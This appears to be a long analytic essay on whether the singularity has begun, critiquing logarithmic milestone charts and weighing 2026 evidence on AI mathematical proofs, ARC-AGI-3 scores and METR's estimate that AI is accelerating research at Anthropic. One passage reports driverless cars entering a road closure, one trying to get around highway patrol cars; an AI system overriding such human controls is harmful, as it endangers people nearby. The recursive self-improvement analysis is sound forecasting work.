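A second objection concerns the charts in Kurzweil's 2005 book that made the singularity look close. They plot major events in the history of life and technology, with the time before the present on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies or divides by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present.

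The blogger Kevin Drum (2005), writing for the Washington Monthly, noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before his book came out. Drum thought Kurzweil was basically right about AI. But when he extended the line to the month before he wrote, it implied that inventions as important as the computer should be arriving about a week apart, and he asked why they weren't.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from his online book The Technium. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

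Suppose a historian at the start of 1900 picks four milestones that happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years earlier.

| Year of the milestone | Years before 1900 | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1800 | 100 | 90 |
| 1890 | 10 | 9 |
| 1899 | 1 | not yet known |

A historian who picks events from 900, 1800, 1890 and 1899 gets gaps that are each nine-tenths of the time left until 1900, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on logarithmic scales. If the historian extends the line, the next three gaps are 0.9 years, about a month and about three days. All the remaining gaps add up to exactly one year, so infinitely many milestones should arrive before 1900 begins. A historian in 2026 who picks events from 1026, 1926, 2016 and 2025 gets the same line and concludes that infinitely many milestones are due before 2026 begins.

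The date comes from the way the chart is built. Its bottom axis shows time before the present, and each step along it is a tenth of the one before, so the axis never reaches the present. A straight line that slopes down in step with that axis can reach zero only at the present, whatever year that is.

Kelly goes too far when he says that *any* chart of this kind shows a singularity now. If milestones had come once a century throughout history, the gap would always be 100 years and the line would be flat. The chart shows that the chosen events crowd together towards the present, but not whether this is because history sped up or because the person choosing them knew more about recent events.

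Kelly makes the same complaint about exponential curves. On a chart with linear axes, the curve's apparent bend moves whenever the scale changes.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil largely agrees about the chart. In an email that Drum published, he wrote that a line on a logarithmic time axis can't be extended into the future, because such an axis doesn't include the future. He meant the plot only to show that events had sped up in the past. Forecasting, he said, requires an ordinary time axis and a check that the technology won't run into a limit.

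In his reply to Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compares the singularity to an event horizon, says it has nothing to do with infinity, and agrees that it isn't a discrete event. But he argues that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. This growth changed how people lived, even though it looks identical to the earlier growth on a logarithmic chart.

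This is a good reply to the claim that no point on an exponential curve matters more than another. But if the level is what counts, a steep curve is no evidence that the singularity has begun, and somebody has to say beforehand which level would be enough. Kurzweil has sometimes done so. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he forecast that a given sum would buy about 10^16 operations a second, and by his own data the result fell short by two orders of magnitude. The missed forecast doesn't help his case, but it shows that he had picked an indicator that might not be met.

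### Why a hyperbola escapes

Kurzweil and Kelly both describe the crowding of milestones as exponential. In the example of 1900, each gap is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the pattern is exponential in the number of milestones. But it is hyperbolic when measured against calendar time, because the gaps reach zero on a fixed date.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found the same in the real list behind one of Kurzweil's charts. The number of milestones per year fits the formula 2.054/(2029 − year) with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be an exact fit. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027 instead of 2029.

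A true hyperbola avoids the "always now" objection because the date of its singularity doesn't move with the observer. By Korotayev's formula, the typical gap between milestones was about 160 years in 1700, 111 in 1800 and 63 in 1900. An observer in 1800 who saw the gap shrinking by 49 years per century would expect it to reach zero 229 years later, in 2029. An observer in 1900 would get the same date. If the gap had instead halved every century, from 160 to 80 to 40, both would have seen the same proportional fall, but they couldn't have predicted a date because the gap would never reach zero.

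World population is a cleaner case than any list of milestones, since a head count doesn't depend on what anyone considers important. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examines a 1960 paper in *Science* that put the date of infinite population at 2026. With data up to 2023, he gets 2030, only four years later than the estimate made more than sixty years earlier.

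This run-up did not lead to a singularity, since population growth had left the hyperbolic path by the mid-1960s, according to *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*. In Yakovenko's account, population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic around 1700. This history is a problem for anyone who treats shortening doubling times as the sign of a beginning, because by that sign a singularity began more than three centuries ago and had stopped by the mid-1960s.

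Korotayev doesn't expect a runaway either. He thinks the date in the late 2020s more probably marks a turning point, after which development slows down.

### Who picks the milestones?

The hyperbola avoids this objection only if its data don't change with the observer, and lists of milestones may not meet that condition. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber makes this point against his own list, which arranges 40,000 years of events so that each interval is half as long as the one before, converging on 2040. He then imagines a historian in 1525. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, and history would converge around 1540.

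Schmidhuber suggests that people may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length the further back they go. A history book written this way would have one chapter on the period from 80 to 160 years ago, one on 160 to 320 and one on 320 to 640. Its chapters would cover shorter and shorter periods as they approached the present, regardless of what had happened in them. He also says that he was born in 1963, would very much like to see the great convergence, and can't expect to live long past 2040, so he may have found the pattern he wanted.

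The list that Kurzweil and Korotayev used comes from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who acknowledges its weaknesses. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he says he collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also included a biology professor's homework assignment.

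His dates have since changed a lot. In 2012 he put the domestication of fire 325,000 years before 2000 and the invention of agriculture 19,200 years before. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives 700,000 and 10,070. Changes of this size barely show on a chart that covers ten orders of magnitude, where misdating an event by a factor of two shifts it by about 3% of the width, so an R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds.

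Modis turns the list into a measure of change by assuming that all the milestones are equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If importance is always the same, the change is one divided by that time, regardless of what the inventions did. A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore counts as twice the change of one followed by another after 100 years.

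Modis ended the 2012 chapter by playing devil's advocate. Somebody had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He conceded that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". The latest milestone in his 2026 list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

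#### What happened to the forecasts

Unlike most indicators, the list produced forecasts with dates. If milestones had kept getting closer together, new ones would have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. Modis preferred a bell-shaped curve on which change was already near its peak, with the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he reported that none of the five milestones projected for 2009 to 2021 had appeared.

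A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the internet. His earlier curve had put that milestone ten years later, so he fitted a new curve, which puts the next one around 2050. He built the new list of milestones from 128 events, 25 of which came from ChatGPT. In the 2026 version, the last three gaps between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, which is some acceleration but not close to runaway acceleration.

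*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same series of milestones can be read as the first half of an S-curve or as a run-up to a singularity. Modis found that the two curves fitted comparably well except at the most recent point. Much of the dispute about milestones therefore depends on one or two recent events, whose importance is the hardest to judge.

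### Five tests for an indicator

These failures suggest what a useful indicator would need:

1. Somebody sets the measure and the threshold before seeing the result.
2. The sign was absent in earlier periods, or at least in those that nobody wants to call a singularity.
3. Switching to another reasonable unit doesn't reverse the answer.
4. It measures something that a definition of the singularity says matters.
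5. Some possible result would count against the claim.

A forecast can meet the first requirement by having a date and still not meet the last, because almost nothing could prove it wrong. Schmidhuber's list put its next milestone in 2020, a quarter of a lifetime before 2040. AI makes that forecast look successful, but it would probably have looked successful anyway, because almost any decade contains something that a sympathetic historian could call a milestone.

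The table applies the tests to five signs that people cite, or could cite, as evidence that the singularity has begun.

| Indicator | Set in advance | Absent earlier | Robust to the unit | Tied to a definition | Able to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of information processing | No: writers chose their units after the growth was obvious | Depends: broadcasting passed speech before 1986, but AI chips still trail human brains | No: crossing dates run from before 1986 to the early 2200s | Yes, to the shift of information processing | Only after someone settles on one unit |
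| Milestone counts | Partly: forecasts had dates, but forecasters chose the events afterwards | No: a historian in 1525 could have found the same crowding | No: grouping the events differently changes the count | Loosely, to von Neumann's idea of accelerating change | Yes: the runaway forecast failed |
| New firms | No: the Stripe letter gives a starting date but no threshold | Doubtful: ordinary booms also produce new firms | Doubtful: registrations can rise while the number of firms with staff doesn't | Hardly: no classic definition mentions them | Yes |
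| Benchmark scores | Mostly: the questions come first, but people choose later which tests to cite | Only on broad tests: computers won at chess decades ago | Partly: the choice of tasks can decide the result | Yes, to Vinge's, if the tests cover what the best minds do | Yes, until models get full marks |
| AI's share of AI research | Not by itself: someone must first name a threshold | Yes for whole projects, no for help with design | No: shares of code, working hours and discoveries can differ widely | Yes, to Good's | Yes |

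Some of the tests matter more than others. Anyone can fix a missing threshold or an ambiguous unit by writing one down and waiting, but there is no way to fix a sign that people could already have seen in 1525. Milestone counts have this second flaw, so they are the least useful of the five, even though their record of dated forecasts is better than most.

AI's share of AI research is the best of these indicators, mainly because it is close to what Good described and has little precedent. Computers have helped to design computers for decades, but they haven't chosen the questions, run the experiments and interpreted the results. A serious problem is that the share depends on what is counted. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code while people still make every important decision, its share is 90% measured by code and close to zero measured by important decisions. Even a large share wouldn't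 by itself show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

Machines' share of information processing could become a decent indicator of the singularity under the definition based on that share, though not under the others. Someone would have to choose one comparison, such as the operations of AI chips against those of all human brains, and keep using it even if another later gave a more dramatic date.

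### What loose signs can still show

Strict tests might have missed the Industrial Revolution. By the figures Perell quotes, world output per person in 1850 was only about 50% above the top of its pre-1800 range. A careful observer in 1800 would have found no threshold set in advance and no clear break in the totals, and would have wrongly concluded that nothing unusual was happening. People still disagree about when the change started, what caused it and what to call it. Runciman lists capitalism, globalisation and luck among the candidates, but says "it is impossible to deny that something happened".

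Kelly thinks people inside a transition can't perceive it, because the change feels continuous to them and the break shows up only in retrospect. He illustrates this with a story in which a caveman announces that the group is talking, using words, and the others assume he has been drinking. If Kelly is right, the lack of a visible break in 2026 is only weak evidence against a singularity. But it isn't evidence for one, because ordinary periods also feel continuous.

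So vague boundaries are no reason to reject the claim that the singularity has begun, but the claim still needs evidence of its own. Its defenders can reasonably say that several weak signs together are stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose that five signs are each twice as likely to appear if a singularity has begun as if it hasn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 32, and someone who started at 10% should move to 78%. But if all five reflect a single cause, such as a boom in AI investment, they are little stronger as evidence than one sign, and that person should move only to about 18%. New firms, benchmark scores and chip sales could all rise together in a boom that later ended as other booms have.

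Anyone making this defence would therefore need to show that the signs have at least partly separate causes, or that the cause they share is the singularity. They would also have to count the signs that didn't move, because in almost any year someone looking through fifty data series can find five that are rising steeply. And they would need to show that the same group of signs did not rise together in an earlier boom, such as the railway boom of the 1840s or the internet boom of the late 1990s.

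If the comparison with the Industrial Revolution holds, the change must also last. Historians could date that revolution afterwards because output per person kept rising long after the first factories had closed. People who think a comparable change began in 2026 can't produce such a record yet, but they can say now what it should contain by, for instance, 2030, and which figures would convince them they were wrong.

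## Have machines become more intelligent than people?

Machines now find mathematical proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find for decades. But to meet Good and Vinge's standard, a machine would have to surpass people across intellectual work in general.

Under Good's definition, no ultraintelligent machine exists if people are still better at even one intellectual activity. A calculator would meet a definition that required superhuman ability at only one. People disagree about where between these extremes to set the requirement, so it helps to know exactly what the systems of 2026 did and how much help they had.

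### Three proofs

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is the clearest case, because a machine did the essential work alone. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies three switches and a position for each. A setting of the whole row obeys a rule if at least one of those three switches is in its specified position, and the puzzle is to determine whether any setting obeys all the rules. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the number to try. Some methods are faster than trying every setting, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that even the best method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this assumption.

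Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much as an average person says and writes in nearly two years, by Thompson's figures.

OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in OpenAI's method as n multiplied by log log n / √(log n), leaving out a constant factor. With logarithms to base 2, the multiplier is 0.75 for 2^64 switches, 0.31 for 2^1,024 and 0.02 for 2^1,048,576. It keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually drops below any positive value of c in the hypothesis.

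The method is useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. This hardly matters for judging the machine's ability, because the question was whether any such method exists, and specialists had failed to find one for 27 years.

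On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers on which AI systems do most of their arithmetic, can have an exponent below 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent describes how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the tables. The textbook way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 operations. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969 and how others had reached about n^2.371 by 2024. OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October. Its November proof works by contradiction. If a method with a lower exponent existed, one could use it to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

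Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model can't simply have been repeating what experts already believed. Human mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the October result.

People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, worked on the problem with Claude that autumn. He says he found the approach by studying a simpler version of the problem and steered towards the right setting for the full one. Claude then outpaced him, using areas of mathematics in which he was not an expert.

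Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independently written checkers had accepted it.

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the three months between Anthropic's partial result and the full proof "the real headline". The speed is remarkable, but the percentages don't show how close the full proof was in August, because even a bound of 99% would have left infinitely many zeros unaccounted for.

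Vinge allowed for a superhuman mind consisting of a person and a machine working closely together, and Alpöge and Claude are a fair candidate in number theory. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared his own proof with other mathematicians months earlier. He wrote the 900-page draft without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, one person could prove the Riemann hypothesis without a machine's help, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be better evidence of superhuman ability, even though it is much less famous.

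### How good is AI at mathematics overall?

OpenAI's October collection shows typical performance better than the three famous proofs do. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) counts the groups as 372 major open problems solved and notes that this is under 10% of those the model tried.

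The 9% success rate shows that AI's mathematical ability has limits. It doesn't show that people are better, because they hadn't solved these problems either.

Fortnow, a computer scientist, also noted that none of the October results helped with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A month later, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he admitted he hadn't imagined that AI would find proofs itself so soon. He had given up predicting what it would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. About three weeks later, Bauschard reports, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs about VP versus VNP, the algebraic version of P versus NP, within five hours of each other. These proofs make Fortnow's remaining prediction seem less likely to hold, though they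 don't settle P versus NP.

The machines are weaker at explaining what they have found. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, quotes Impagliazzo as calling the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and his group prepared a clearer one before the release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that outside experts must help turn into understanding. Alpöge published only the Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide he wrote with the help of three AI systems, but it still takes thirteen steps for granted. Explaining a proof so that others can use its ideas is part of a mathematician's job, and good human authors still seem better at it.

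### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can explore, remember what happened and plan, which are more ordinary skills than proving theorems. It puts the agent into interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%.

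| Month in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Faisal reports the November score on the adapted setup, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure for the standard setup.

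The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard version lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the company let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, retain its reasoning from previous moves and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

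Constantin's title is only partly right. The adapted setup accounts for the last 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's score, but its 62.7% on the standard setup was already far above the March results. People also take the test with their memories intact, so it seems fair to let a model keep its reasoning. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels.

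A high score doesn't require a broadly intelligent system, though. Faisal reports that the group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a program that anyone can download and run offline. The test did show a gap between what people and machines could do, but the gap lasted only about six months.

### Where people still do better

FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept an AI-written change. A change can pass every automatic test and still be unwelcome, for instance because it duplicates existing code or makes later changes harder. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

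That score alone doesn't show that the model is worse than a good programmer, because project maintainers also reject a lot of human work. But Good's definition requires a machine far better than the best programmers, and such a machine should rarely write changes that a maintainer would reject.

Driverless cars had trouble with a situation that most drivers would understand. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

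The two findings are compatible. Road closures are rare, so a car can misinterpret them badly and still perform excellently on average. Working out why police cars are blocking the road requires much more reasoning than steering does. However, we can't infer much from the incident about the models that prove theorems, because those models weren't controlling the car.

There is less evidence about long projects without a clear right answer. Marcus expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", but he presents this as a suspicion. Bauschard gives two examples on the other side, which show that AI can help with research outside mathematics. In one, a historian used an OpenAI model that took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. In the other, a Stanford physicist posted a proposal on quantum gravity after working with GPT-6 Astra for months.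 Neither example shows that AI surpasses people in such research, since the sketchbook question was narrow and the physicist was involved throughout.

### Why checkable tasks advance faster

A computer can check whether a proof or a solution to a puzzle game is right. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes whatever earned good marks more likely. If a program does the marking, the model can practise on millions of attempts that nobody has to read, whereas a person who needs an hour to judge each attempt would take half a year of full-time work to mark a thousand.

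Automatic checking also helps after training. If a model finds a correct proof on only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99^500). A checker such as Lean can then identify the correct proofs. Without a checker, there is no quick way to tell which of the 500 proofs are correct, and only about five will be. Parts of OpenAI's October collection had this problem. Maier reports that the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

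Planning a wedding, one of Williams's examples of what AI might still struggle with, offers much poorer feedback. The result comes months later, each wedding happens only once, and the couple and their guests may disagree about how well it went. Driving falls in between. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but engineers have to think of strange situations before they can train a car to handle them.

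So the most impressive evidence for superhuman intelligence comes from the kind of task on which AI should do best, and it doesn't show that the same systems are equally good at everything else. But the gap may not be permanent. If someone built a reliable automatic way to judge whether a maintainer would accept a change, developers could train models on that too.

### Is it enough to be superhuman in some fields?

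Musk's case for the singularity relied on AI being "superhuman at many things", but machines surpassed people at some tasks decades ago without bringing about a singularity. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Many people had thought that great chess required great general intelligence, but Deep Blue couldn't play draughts.

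The best reply is that mathematical research is far more general than chess. Chess has fixed rules and pieces, while a mathematician may have to invent new concepts or connect distant fields. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure" a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Engineers built Deep Blue only to play chess, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, and could also finish a Pokémon game.

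This reply defeats the comparison with chess, but it doesn't show how far the generality extends. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July supported this view, because the model had proved a famous conjecture but did badly at simple puzzle games on the official setup. Its successors mastered those games over the following months, which counted against the view.

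Yudkowsky gave another reason to take the Riemann proof seriously. In a post that Williams quotes, he called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Most other signs weren't named in advance. But a sign that was may still not measure general intelligence, since chess was also named in advance and didn't.

Because machines' abilities are so uneven, an overall comparison with people depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose the best person scores 100 at both mathematics and planning events, while a machine scores 200 at mathematics and 50 at planning. If both count equally, the machine averages 125, which is higher than the person's 100. If planning counts for four-fifths of the total, the machine's score falls to 80. Nobody has a neutral way to set the weights, which is one reason Riemer and Peter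 reject the idea of a single ladder of intelligence.

Musk's version is therefore true but weak. A stronger version became true in 2026, when machines surpassed the best specialists at finding proofs across much of mathematics and theoretical computer science. The superhuman pairing of person and machine that Vinge described may exist in number theory, but his definition requires a mind that is superhuman in general, and the results on software and explanation are evidence that this requirement has not been met. Good's definition is clearly not met.

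Machines might not meet Good's definition until long after the question had stopped mattering. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except writing jokes would fail it, but could still start an intelligence explosion, because that would depend on its skill at AI research.

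## Has AI begun to improve itself?

AI now does much of the work of building better AI, and at Anthropic it has probably helped to double the pace of progress. An intelligence explosion would also require each gain in ability to bring the next one sooner, and the evidence up to early December 2026 doesn't show this happening.

### Assistance, speed-up and explosion

People who say that the loop of recursive self-improvement has started may mean any of three things: assistance, speed-up or explosion.

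Assistance means researchers use AI in their work, for example to write the code for an experiment. Speed-up means models improve measurably faster as a result. Explosion means the pace of improvement keeps rising because each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Suppose a laboratory used to make one major improvement a year. If its staff now write code in half the time but still make one improvement a year because they have to wait for a free computer, they have only assistance. If they make a steady two a year, they have a speed-up. In an explosion, each improvement would take less time than the last. The first might take six months, the second five and the third four.

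The philosopher-turned-forecaster's question is often "when will AI do all the research?", but that is separate from what happens afterwards.

 

In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought researcher Davidson (2026) divides the AI self-improvement loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. One weak link is enough to prevent acceleration, so progress might not accelerate even if AI took over all of the research next year.

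### The condition for an explosion

Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Capability here means the amount of research labour AI can supply with a given stock of chips. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and the faster this happens, the lower r is.

Suppose AI does all the research. To double capability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But after each doubling, AI can do twice as much research per month, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.89 if r is 1.2, and 1.19 if r is 0.8.

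| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years |

If r stays above 1, growth is hyperbolic. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit within about nine years, though physical limits would prevent this and r would probably fall as good ideas ran out. At 0.8, AI keeps improving itself but more and more slowly, so self-improvement alone is not enough to produce the intelligence explosion Good described.

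In 2025, researchers at Forethought estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. That range covers everything from a feedback loop that dies out to one that accelerates very quickly.

The formula also holds only if a lack of computing power doesn't slow research. AI would need chips to test its ideas, as human researchers do. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In that model, doubling the labour without adding chips raises software progress by only 46%.

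If r counts labour and chips together, and the number of chips is fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If r is 1.2, each doubling would take 22% longer than the one before. An estimate of r that already allows for a fixed number of chips only needs to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, so it matters a lot which kind of estimate is used.

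### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October before a planned public sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is the plan, Anthropic presumably hasn't closed the loop yet.

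Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input. Meeting the threshold would establish that progress is speeding up, but not that an intelligence explosion is under way.

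Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

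Anthropic's index of research automation reportedly rose from about 1% in early 2026 to over 25% by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from Anthropic's graph of its research tasks by level of automation, and conclude that by late 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

A rising share of automated tasks is good evidence that AI is assisting research, but a poor measure of how much faster research is going. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If people do 100 tasks a month and AI adds 33 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is about 25%, but people have as much work as before.

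### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best public evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

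METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

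When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Low early scores would make the later rise look steeper, so part of the acceleration would be measurement error.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's recent unreleased models make it harder to argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same, a reading that the public models alone would allow. He also points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. So the researchers are unlikely to have simply found what they were hoping for.

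However, outsiders can't check most of the argument and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR itself was quite uncertain, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

#### Did reasoning models cause it?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

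METR partly agrees, since it thinks that factors other than AI's help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes the *current* fast pace mostly to AI. That the pace has stayed fast isn't enough to show this. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and nobody credited it to coding agents, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

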